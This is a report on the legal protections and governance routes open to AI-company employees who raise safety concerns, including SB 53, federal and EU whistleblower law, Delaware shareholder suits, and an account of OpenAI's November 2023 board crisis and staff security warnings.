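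California's SB 53 explicitly allows an engineer to report to the attorney general, and she can call a state hotline. The law bars developers from making or enforcing confidentiality agreements that prevent a protected report. It also permits disclosure to "a federal authority", which probably includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests AI models, but not its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute.

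METR may understand the note better than any of them, but it is a private organisation and is not on the list. If the engineer sends METR the note on her own initiative, the company can enforce her confidentiality agreement and dismiss her. Anthropic, however, has told its staff to share most kinds of information with METR, so an employee who stays within those instructions does not breach her agreement. But if a manager later punished her for what she told METR, SB 53 would give her no claim based on that conversation. She would do better to report the same facts to her manager or the attorney general as well, since the law would protect that report.

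### Proving retaliation

Employers rarely admit to firing somebody for raising a concern. Sayidali and colleagues mention the OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch, for reasons the company said were unrelated. They argue that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such cases, which discourages everyone who still works there from raising concerns.

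SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove. The engineer has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal, even if other factors did too. The company then has to show by clear and convincing evidence, a much stricter standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees.

She can also ask for a temporary order before the trial. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred. In deciding, it must consider whether her treatment will scare her colleagues into staying silent. An appeal does not suspend the order. If a court put her back in her job, her equity might continue to vest during the case, and that equity could be worth more to her than her salary.

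None of this lets the engineer stop the launch. Only the attorney general can sue a company for breaking its framework, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. That is small for a company with tens of billions of dollars in annual revenue, although a public finding that it misled people about safety could cost it much more. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymised information about the whistleblower reports received. Until then, outsiders have little idea how many people have used the law.

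Sophie Luskin criticizes the law in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025), but she sees a step forward in its secure channel, its protection of internal reports and its requirement to post employees' rights in the workplace. The posting requirement matters because an engineer with eight days to act is unlikely to look up the Labor Code.

### Federal and European whistleblower law

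The United States has no federal law written for AI whistleblowers. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025, and the Senate referred it to its health, education and labour committee, according to the U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). The bill had sponsors from both parties. Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* reports that more than 20 public interest organisations soon urged Congress to pass it.

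In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, probably including his. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), but a month later it was unclear what they would do about AI.

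The bill is broader than SB 53. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their job. They could report violations of federal law, a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public, or security weaknesses that might let a foreign power steal AI technology. The engineer would not need to predict 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage.

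The act also has gaps. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (July 2026) warn that the act could leave out evaluators whom a company hires to test its models, as well as employees who report violations of state AI law. The second gap matters because SB 53, a state law, contains some of the most detailed duties that a developer can violate. The engineer might get federal protection for reporting the danger from the monitor but not for reporting that the company had broken its framework.

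Congress could also weaken California's existing protections. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports on a legislative package from Representative Jay Obernolte, who also sponsors the House version of the whistleblower bill. The office of his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, says the package would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a federal replacement without equivalent duties would leave employees with fewer violations to report. It is unclear whether the package would affect SB 53's ban on retaliation.

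Article 87 of the EU AI Act extended the European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the act from 2 August 2026. The directive protects contractors, shareholders and former staff as well as employees, if they had reasonable grounds to believe that what they reported was true. They can report inside the company or to a public authority, and the European Commission's AI Office has run a reporting channel since November 2025. A company that receives a report has to acknowledge it within seven days and give feedback within three months. If the employee is then treated badly, the employer has to prove that it had justified reasons unrelated to the report.

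An employee in the EU can also disclose her concerns publicly and remain protected if the authorities have not acted in time or if she reasonably believes the public faces an imminent or obvious danger. SB 53 has no equivalent. A private conversation with an evaluator such as METR is neither a report to an authority nor a public disclosure, so it may not be protected in the EU either. The report must also concern a breach of EU law, which under the directive includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without strictly breaking it. The AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and an employee can cite that duty.

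The EU directive works through member states' national laws, so it is much more useful to an engineer in Dublin than to one in San Francisco. It does not cover Google DeepMind's London staff because Britain has left the EU, but British law protects workers who reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and shows a danger to health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law.

### Labour law, securities rules and trade secrets

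In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together to improve their pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. It excludes supervisors and managers, which rules out many senior researchers. The Act would probably protect a petition against confidentiality rules that stop staff from discussing their own treatment, but probably not a petition to delay a model because it might harm the public, unless staff could tie it to their own working conditions. Employees can also lose protection by attacking their company's product. In 1953, the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets criticising the quality of their station's programmes without mentioning their dispute over pay and conditions.

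Securities law protects people who report that a company has misled its investors. Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) bars anyone, including private companies, from using a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from telling the SEC about a possible violation. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is the main protection for employees who complain only to their managers, but it applies mostly to companies with publicly traded securities. It has therefore covered staff at Alphabet and Meta for years and staff at Anthropic since its listing, but it will not cover staff at OpenAI until OpenAI sells securities to the public. Employees have 180 days to file a complaint under the Act with the Department of Labor.

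These rules protect our engineer only if she reasonably believes that Anthropic has deceived investors. If Anthropic told them that its monitors reliably catch cyberattacks, her test results could show that the statement was false. If it warned them instead that its safeguards might fail, as companies often do when they list their risks, she has little evidence of deception to report.

She may also fear that the company will sue her for revealing how its technology works. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity under trade-secret law to anyone who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She can therefore show a lawyer the design of the monitor before she decides what to do. The immunity does not cover disclosures to METR, a journalist or a colleague at another company, and it does not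 excuse breaking into files she had no right to open.

### Looking at the company's records

Many employees of AI companies also own shares, which gives them some rights that other employees lack. OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law determines what their shareholders can inspect and whom they can sue.

Under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, a shareholder with even one share can demand to see certain company records. The shareholder must make the request in good faith and describe its purpose and the records sought with reasonable precision. The purpose must be proper, meaning reasonably related to the person's interests as a shareholder. Investigating possible mismanagement can qualify if the shareholder has some evidence of it. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (2025)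 cites two recent Delaware decisions as signs that the purpose test is still easy to meet.

However, shareholders can now inspect fewer company records. Delaware courts used to allow inspection of emails when formal documents were not enough (Perkins Coie, 2025), but amendments in 2025 limited inspection to a defined list. The list includes minutes of board and committee meetings and the materials directors received in connection with their decisions (JD Supra's *Amendment of Section 220 of the Delaware General Corporate Law*). To inspect anything else, a shareholder must show a "compelling need" and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific record is essential (Mondaq's *Dexit Strategy*).

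An employee could thus find out whether the safety committee saw her test results before it allowed a launch. Getting executives' messages about withholding those results would be much harder. She probably couldn't publish what she found, either. Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025) notes that companies may reasonably restrict how shareholders use the records and may redact material unrelated to the stated purpose of the request. Some start-ups also ask staff to waive inspection rights when they accept equity, so she should check her grant agreement first.

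### Suing directors who ignored a warning

Shareholders can use the records to bring a *Caremark claim*, named after a 1996 Delaware case. They have to show either that the directors made no real effort to set up a system for learning about serious problems, or that they had such a system and deliberately ignored its warnings. The directors must have acted in bad faith, not just carelessly. The claim belongs to the company, so any money the directors pay goes to it and not to the shareholder who sued.

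Courts dismiss most of these claims, but two about product safety survived early challenges. In 2019, the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a claim against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had given customers listeria and killed three of them. The board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety. In 2021, a Delaware court allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors after two crashes of the 737 MAX. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, and Boeing agreed to create an ombudsman for employees' concerns.

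OpenAI and Anthropic both have board committees for safety, so the complaint that succeeded against Blue Bell would probably fail against them. A shareholder would have to show that the directors received a serious warning and consciously did nothing. She would usually also have to connect the warning to a breach of law, because Delaware courts are reluctant to punish directors for misjudging a lawful business risk. In 2022, they dismissed a claim over the hacking of the software company SolarWinds, partly because the shareholders had not shown that the directors let the company itself break the law.

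Under SB 53, if directors know that the company is violating its published framework and let it continue, a shareholder can argue that the directors are tolerating a breach of state law, not merely taking a risk. No court is known to have accepted this argument about an AI company, but it follows from how judges have distinguished lawful risks from unlawful ones.

### Enforcing the public purpose

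Shareholders of a public benefit corporation may also be able to sue its directors for failing to balance profit against the company's stated purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Section 367 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires the plaintiffs to own, individually or together, at least 2 percent of the outstanding shares on the day they sue. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they need only 2 percent or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

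At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion in March 2026, 2 percent comes to about $17 billion:

0.02 × $852 billion = $17.04 billion

This is only approximate, because the law counts shares, and different classes of share in a private company can have different values. By this estimate, if each employee owned $5 million of shares, 3,408 of them would have to sue together. A few large investors could reach the threshold much more easily, but they may not want to slow down a profitable product.

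If OpenAI listed its shares at the same valuation, the threshold would fall by a factor of 8,520 to $2 million, or about 0.00023 percent of the company. Twenty employees with $100,000 each in shares could bring the suit, and so could one senior researcher with $2 million. The threshold is $2 million for any listed public benefit corporation worth more than $100 million, since 2 percent of $100 million is $2 million. Anthropic's staff have therefore had the lower threshold since its listing. Nobody can bring this suit at Alphabet, Meta or SpaceX because they are ordinary corporations.

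Some of what employees call equity does not count as shares. An option is a right to buy a share later, and a restricted stock unit is a promise to deliver one, so neither is a share until the company issues the stock. Restricted stock does count, because the company issues it at the start, though it can take the stock back if the employee leaves early. OpenAI's old "profit participation units" gave staff a claim on profits, not shares in a corporation. OpenAI's for-profit company has had ordinary stock since its reorganisation in October 2025, but an employee would still need to hold issued shares, not just a promise of them, to have a shareholder's rights.

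At many private companies, restricted stock units turn into shares only after the employee has worked long enough and the company has listed or been sold. A listing can therefore help staff both by turning their units into shares and by lowering the ownership threshold for suing. They may still be unable to challenge earlier decisions, because Section 367 leaves in place the usual rules for suing on a company's behalf, including that the plaintiff must have owned shares at the time of the decision she challenges. For example, an engineer whose units become shares in June generally can't bring such a suit over a launch in May.

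Plaintiffs who reach the threshold can sue, but the law strongly favours the directors. A director satisfies her duties if her decision was informed and disinterested, and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company does not by itself make her interested. An engineer therefore couldn't win just by showing that the directors stood to profit from the launch along with the other shareholders.

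*Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes a July 2026 case in which the Delaware Court of Chancery applied this protection. MPower Financing, a student lender, was short of cash, and a committee of independent directors approved a rescue that let two of its lenders raise their stake from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the directors should have sought the best price, as directors of an ordinary corporation must when they sell control. The court dismissed the suit, holding that directors of a public benefit corporation have no such duty because it would conflict with the balancing that the law requires of them. The shareholders had accepted that the committee was independent and had challenged only how it weighed their own financial interests.

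The ruling could help or hurt employees who want a launch delayed. Directors who hold back a lucrative model can cite it if investors complain, but directors who approve the launch get the same protection, provided they informed themselves and had no conflict of interest. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that public lawsuits against directors over a company's purpose are rare, and many of the scholars it cites doubt that such suits could hold directors to account. Even without a suit, the law entitles shareholders to a statement at least every two years on how well the company has promoted its purpose, including the standards the board used to measure this.

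Employees have even less power to sue the bodies that control the boards. Anthropic's legal advisers have said that the company, or groups of shareholders who have held large enough stakes for long enough, can enforce the terms of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Amoral Drift* points out that shareholders might sue trustees who harm the company, but would be unlikely to sue those who let it pursue an unsafe and profitable strategy. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit, so it has no shareholders. Usually only its directors or a state attorney general could sue to enforce its duties, which is why some critics of OpenAI have appealed to the attorneys general.

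### Why put the warning in writing?

A director who ignores a warning may have to explain why years later. In a Caremark case, the hardest thing to prove is usually what the directors knew. If the engineer told a director over coffee that the monitor was weak, the director may honestly remember the conversation differently. A dated memo that gives the number of break-ins, the number missed and the promise in the framework makes it much harder to dispute what the director was told.

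Whether shareholders can see the memo also depends on where it was sent. They can inspect materials that the board received in connection with its decisions, so they should be able to see a memo included in the papers for a board meeting about a launch. They probably can't see one that the engineer emailed to a vice president. A letter to a director may also fall outside the list of documents they can inspect if the board never made a decision about it, and a shareholder might then have to prove a compelling need to see it. Plaintiffs can demand emails and other documents more widely if their lawsuit survives the first attempt to dismiss it, but they need enough evidence to get that far.

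A warning can help the directors too. If they read the memo, order new tests and then approve the launch, they have good evidence that their decision was informed, and a suit over the company's purpose would probably fail. The engineer has still achieved something, because the monitor was tested. If the directors approve the launch without reading the memo, they have a weaker claim to have been informed, so they have a selfish reason to take a clear written warning seriously, even from somebody they consider mistaken.

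The memo can also protect its writer. In a retaliation case under SB 53, she has to show that her report contributed to her dismissal, which is easier if the report has a date, a named recipient and a plain reference to the danger or the broken rule. An anonymous report is weaker evidence of this, because the company can say it didn't know she had made it. If she keeps her own copy by sending confidential test results to a personal account, the company may argue that it would have dismissed her for that alone, and under SB 53 it wins if it can prove this.

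## Why did OpenAI's employees prevail over its board in November 2023?

OpenAI's employees have prevailed against its board once, in a five-day dispute in November 2023. On Friday 17 November, the directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. By the end of Monday, 747 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned, and late on Tuesday the directors agreed to take him back. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats.

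The employees were defending an executive, not asking for a safer product. The directors had dismissed him after hearing complaints from two of OpenAI's most senior technical staff, both of whom then signed the letter demanding his return.

Much of the evidence comes from Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused its leaders of betraying its charitable purpose. The main participants testified under oath in 2025 and 2026. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk lost because he sued too late, so the court never decided whether the witnesses were right about Altman.

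### The board and the memo

A nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business in 2023, and the nonprofit's directors chose their own successors. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in the company, but neither Microsoft nor the staff could vote out a director.

Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, who was president and chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo of Quora; Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. None of these three held shares in OpenAI. Sutskever voted with them to remove Altman, giving them four of the six votes.

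The four directors who removed Sam Altman would have been one vote short at the start of 2023, when the board had nine members. Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd had since left. *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a LessWrong post that reproduces selected pages of his sworn interview from October 2025, shows that Sutskever had considered replacing Altman for at least a year and had been waiting for a majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

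The new majority was fragile. In October 2023, Toner published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic. He thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director to write it, and at least once he supported removing her from the board. If an ally of Altman had replaced her, the vote would have been three to three.

Sutskever had discussed Altman's conduct with the independent directors for some time before one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked Sutskever whether he had screenshots. Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo only to the independent directors, using a form of disappearing email, because he expected Altman to make the discussions "disappear" if Altman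 heard about them. Sutskever also sent the board a similar memo about Brockman.

Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever believed what she told him and did not check it with the other people involved. The memo included a claim that Altman had been pushed out of his previous job, running the start-up investor Y Combinator. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, but he never asked Lightcap about it. He suggested that the directors speak to several colleagues, but he did not know whether they had. He said in the deposition that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

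Murati has backed up part of the memo in recorded testimony, saying that Altman had told different people opposite things and had at times deceived her (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). So the directors had firsthand evidence of Murati's dealings with Altman, but much weaker evidence for the stories she had passed on about other people.

### Friday to Tuesday

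On Friday, Sutskever invited Altman to a video call with the board and read out a short statement dismissing him. On legal advice, the directors told the public only that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them. They told Microsoft just before the announcement. Murati became interim chief executive. The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he and three senior researchers resigned from the company that day.

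Many employees stood to lose money if Altman did not return. When the board dismissed him, Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to complete a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would let many employees sell shares, in some cases for millions of dollars. Within hours, Thrive put the deal on hold and suggested that it would go ahead only if Altman came back.

After Altman's removal, the executives met the directors and told them that OpenAI would not survive without him and that its collapse would defeat its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that letting the company collapse could be consistent with the mission. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that this was "definitely" not one of them.

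That weekend the directors also considered merging with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership and that Dario and Daniela Amodei joined a call to discuss it. He was very unhappy about the idea and remembered the other directors, especially Toner, as more supportive. He did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had contacted the other first. The talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

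Altman was by now trying to get his job back. In a text exchange quoted by Fortune (2026), he asked Murati whether things were "directionally good or bad", and she answered, "Sam this is very bad". On Sunday, talks on his return failed and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former chief executive of the video-streaming company Twitch. Late that night, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at the company.

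The employees' letter went out on Monday. Its central threat was that the signatories would join Altman at Microsoft "imminently unless all current board members resign" (Fortune, 2023). They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had positions for everyone at OpenAI. They wanted Altman and Brockman reinstated and two new independent directors appointed. They also accused the board of negotiating in bad faith and failing to produce evidence against Altman.

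Murati and Sutskever both signed the letter, which called on the board members, including Sutskever, to resign. DailyAI reproduces a post in which Sutskever wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions and would do everything he could to reunite the company.

D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley held out. On Tuesday, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, publicly promised OpenAI's staff jobs at matching pay. That night, the two sides announced a settlement under which Altman returned as chief executive, though he and Brockman did not immediately regain their board seats. D'Angelo stayed on the board, joined by Bret Taylor, a former technology chief of Facebook, as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. The departing directors obtained a promise of an outside investigation into their allegations.

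Altman and Microsoft strongly influenced who replaced them. Altman had suggested to Nadella a board of exactly these three men, with Taylor to handle the investigation. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* describes another thread in which Altman and Microsoft executives discussed candidates for the new board. Its title comes from Scott's reaction to Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business. On 30 November, Taylor (2023) wrote that he intended to step away once the board had stabilised the company and recruited new members. He was still chairman when he testified in May 2026, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

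### How many employees signed?

Published counts of signatures range from 500 to 747, mainly because people kept signing throughout Monday. Reports also differed on the size of the company. Fortune's early count was more than 500 of 700 employees, while PYMNTS, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported more than 500 of 770. Most later reports used 770.

McKay updated his count three times that day in *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*, without giving a time zone. *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* put the number of employees threatening to quit at 738 in the late afternoon. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported the highest figure, 747. The next day, Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) still reported "at least 725", which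 was true but out of date.

| Time on Monday 20 November | Signatories | Share of 770 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reports | More than 500 | 65% | Fortune, PYMNTS |
| 11:45 a.m. | More than 650 | 84% | McKay |
| 2:11 p.m. | More than 700 | 91% | McKay |
| 5:10 p.m. Eastern time | 738 | 96% | *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* |
| 6:58 p.m. | More than 737 | 96% | McKay |
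| End of the day | 747 | 97% | The Irish Times |

The common figure of "about 700 out of 770" dates from Monday afternoon, and 747 is a better count of everyone who signed the letter. The signers threatened to leave, but nobody knows how many would have done so, because the board gave in first.

### Did the board dismiss Altman over safety?

Taylor and Summers say that safety concerns did not cause Altman's dismissal. The law firm they hired to investigate, WilmerHale, interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024, but not the full report, and Altman rejoined the board the same day. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) reports that WilmerHale found the directors had "broad discretion" to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm attributed the dismissal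 to a loss of trust, not to worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances.

Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that senior leaders had privately told them of a culture of lying at OpenAI. The two directors said they had concluded that the board could not oversee the company while Altman ran it. Toner added in a podcast that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist that the review had rejected the idea that any safety concern required replacing Altman. They also wrote that they had found him forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact with the company.

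These accounts conflict less than they seem to. WilmerHale described what had *not* prompted the decision, and the former directors do not claim that they dismissed Altman to stop a dangerous product. At the trial, according to Robertson and Lopatto (2026), Toner blamed a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour rather than any single act. She also said she had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and had not been surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. A director who knows so little cannot tell whether a product is safe, so her distrust of the chief executive is a safety problem even if she has no complaint about any particular product.

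One part of Sutskever's memo does concern a safety decision. In it, he accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, whom he described as general counsel, thought about the Deployment Safety Board. OpenAI and Microsoft used this panel to review models before release. The accusation concerned GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever never asked Kwon about it, and at his deposition he did not know whether the panel had reviewed the model or whether Altman had wanted it to. The memo is some evidence that safety was among the directors' reasons, but it does little to show that Altman had tried to avoid a safety check.

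WilmerHale's findings deserve some weight, since its lawyers saw far more documents than the public has. However, the report is unpublished, so outsiders cannot check it, and Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board after Altman proposed them. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt the two men's independence, but was too far removed from the investigation to judge it.

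The sworn testimony also corrects other parts of the story. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) still described the dismissal as a response to concerns about Altman's candour, particularly on AI safety, and noted later reports that Murati and Sutskever had raised doubts about him. Testimony now shows that Sutskever started the process by approaching Toner, and that Murati supplied most of his evidence. This makes it hard to accept the claim by one of Altman's advisers that the dismissal was a coup by effective altruists, members of a movement that takes catastrophic risks from AI especially seriously. Sutskever also rejected a newspaper's account that he had expected the staff to cheer. He said he had not expected them to "feel strongly either way", which was perhaps a worse misjudgement, because it left the board with no plan for keeping them.

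### Why the threat to leave worked

A small model can illustrate why the directors had to take the letter seriously. Its numbers are invented, and the employee in it cares only about money.

Suppose an engineer has $1 million of unvested equity, which she loses if she resigns. She could earn the same salary elsewhere, so her decision depends only on the equity. Its value falls in proportion to *s*, the share of her colleagues who leave, and reaches zero if everybody leaves.

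Value of staying = $1,000,000 × (1 − *s*)

An employee without an outside offer gets $0 by leaving. Even if 95 percent of her colleagues go, her equity is still worth $50,000, so she does better by staying. The directors could therefore doubt a petition signed by 95 percent of the staff, because each signatory would have a financial reason to back out at the last moment.

Now suppose Microsoft offers her $1 million of its own shares, vesting on the same dates. She takes off $100,000 for the trouble of moving and the risk that the offer falls through, so leaving is worth $900,000 to her whatever her colleagues do. She should leave if

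$1,000,000 × (1 − *s*) < $900,000

which means that *s* must be more than 10 percent, or 77 people in a company of 770.

| Colleagues who leave | Value of staying | Leaving without an offer | Leaving with a matching offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000,000 | $0 | $900,000 |
| 10 (1.3%) | $987,000 | $0 | $900,000 |
| 77 (10%) | $900,000 | $0 | $900,000 |
| 500 (65%) | $351,000 | $0 | $900,000 |
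| 747 (97%) | $30,000 | $0 | $900,000 |

If she expects fewer than 77 colleagues to leave, she stays, and so does everyone who reasons as she does. If she expects more, she leaves, which gives the next person a stronger reason to follow. The same group could therefore stay or leave, depending on what its members expect of one another. They can see what to expect as the list of names on a letter grows. If she had trusted Microsoft less and valued its offer at only $500,000, half of her colleagues would have had to leave before she did, but more than half had already signed by the time of the first reports.

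She would still prefer to get Altman back. Suppose she also owns $500,000 of vested shares that she had hoped to sell to Thrive. She keeps them wherever she works, so they don't affect her choice between staying and leaving, but they are worth nothing if everyone else goes. She has $1.5 million if Altman returns and $900,000 if the whole staff moves to Microsoft. So she has good reason to hope the threat works, and to carry it out if it doesn't.

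The threat fails when only a few specialists make it. Suppose ten safety researchers threaten to leave because a monitor is too weak. Their departure would cut the equity's value by 1.3 percent, leaving $987,000 for anyone who stays. Even with a matching offer, each of the ten would lose $87,000 by leaving. Some may care enough about the monitor to accept that loss and leave. But their colleagues would have no financial reason to follow, and the directors may prefer losing ten people to delaying a profitable launch.

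This last result assumes that all employees are equally valuable, but they aren't. If the ten were the only people who knew how to train the next model, and the equity lost half its value without them, staying would be worth $500,000 and their threat would be serious. Safety researchers are rarely in that position, because a company can usually launch its next model without them.

### Why did so many people sign?

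The model includes only money, but people had other reasons to sign, including loyalty to Altman. The model cannot explain why Brockman and the three researchers resigned on Friday, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job and before they could know how many colleagues would follow. But signing did not prove loyalty, since Murati and Sutskever signed after giving the directors evidence against Altman. Sutskever testified that he changed sides because he thought refusing to take Altman back would destroy OpenAI.

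The share sale gave nearly everyone else a financial reason to sign, and Thrive had let them know that the sale depended on Altman. How much this mattered is hard to measure because nobody has published a breakdown of signatories by equity. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever said he had not been worried about losing his own equity, which he valued at about $7 billion by the time of the trial. Two facts suggest that money was not the whole explanation. Scott publicly promised to match people's pay on Tuesday, after nearly everyone had signed. And when about 700 people had signed, the list included only five of the ten people who wrote one OpenAI paper on understanding how models work, although researchers were paid in equity too. This second fact is weak evidence, since ten people are a tiny sample and at least one of them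 had already left the company.

Peer pressure probably explains the later signatures better than the early ones, because a missing name is easy to notice once 500 colleagues have signed a public list. Employees who hesitated received pleading calls and messages. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher who did not sign, later said that there had been pressure to do so, according to *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*. He agreed that the directors should resign but objected to details of the letter, particularly that it did not insist on an independent new board. The letter did ask for new independent directors, so he may have wanted firmer guarantees. According to the same post, many of those who had not signed were gone within six months. The company may have frozen them out, or they may have already disliked where OpenAI was going and would have left anyway.

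The directors weakened their position further by not explaining their decision. Employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and an accusation without details from directors many of them had hardly met. Nadella couldn't find out the reason either. The people who could have explained it to the staff did not. Toner testified that Murati had seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her own conversations with the directors had contributed to the decision. A statement from Murati that weekend would probably have divided the employees, or at least slowed the letter.

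Publishing the memo might not have helped, because Kwon, Lightcap and the others could have disputed what it said about them. Sutskever had not checked those claims with them, and he did not know whether any other director had. He thought the board had rushed the dismissal because its members were inexperienced. A few more weeks of interviews might have given the directors a case they could defend to the staff, but waiting would also have increased the risk that Altman would find out and remove one of them first.

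The board's silence and the share sale were probably the main reasons nearly every employee signed the letter, with peer pressure adding the last hundred or so names. The board could have explained itself, but it had no way to counter Microsoft's offer to hire the staff. If the employees had trusted the directors more, fewer would have signed, but those who did could still have left without losing much.

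### Investors on the employees' side

It is still odd that the directors gave way, since a threat to ruin OpenAI should have had little effect on them. Murati had texted Altman that sending them the letter "wouldn't matter", because they "don't care if everyone quits" and only wanted to keep him from controlling advanced AI. The independent directors had no shares to lose, and Toner had already told the executives that the end of the company could be consistent with its mission.

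But Microsoft's offer also made it worse for the directors to refuse to reinstate Altman. If they refused, he would keep developing AI at Microsoft with nearly the same researchers, and no nonprofit board would have any power over him. By giving in, they at least kept D'Angelo on the board and obtained an investigation. Toner described the choice as reinstating Altman or watching the company fall apart.

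The interests of OpenAI's staff and investors aligned in November 2023. Thrive wanted to buy the shares that employees wanted to sell, and Microsoft wanted to protect its investment and keep working with the people who built the models. The directors could have held out for a while against the staff alone, perhaps by raising pay or hiring replacements. With Microsoft and Thrive also against them, they had little to offer anyone who stayed.

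Employees who wanted to slow the company down could not count on the same help. If the 747 signatories had demanded a six-month delay to GPT-4 Turbo, Microsoft would have had little reason to reward them, because it sold access to OpenAI's models. Some signatories could have found jobs at rival laboratories, but few companies could have hired 700 people at once and replaced all their equity. Leaving would again have been worth nothing to anyone without an offer, so the directors could reasonably have expected most signatories to stay.

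## What did OpenAI's safety staff achieve by warning the board and leaving?

Up to 2025, OpenAI's safety staff achieved little by warning executives and directors. They achieved more after leaving, when some of them took their complaints to reporters and state officials.

### Early warnings about security

Some OpenAI employees were complaining about the company's security before it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. In a Reuters report that NDTV carried in November 2026, five people familiar with the matter said staff had raised the problem with top executives and the board. They thought outsiders, including foreign governments, could easily get details of OpenAI's technology.

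OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access could read about projects they had no part in. Much of its research documentation was on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and Slack, a workplace chat service. Staff often changed the sandboxes, the sealed-off environments where they tested new models, and OpenAI did not regularly check whether the changes made them less secure.

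Fixing these problems would have slowed down research, because people build on their colleagues' work more easily when they can see all of it. Some of the employees concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about fixing them. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that the leaders of AI companies "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

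OpenAI replies that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories, and that its shared repository never held model weights. It has since restricted access to sensitive work and begun regular security reviews of its internal tools. In August 2026, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security.

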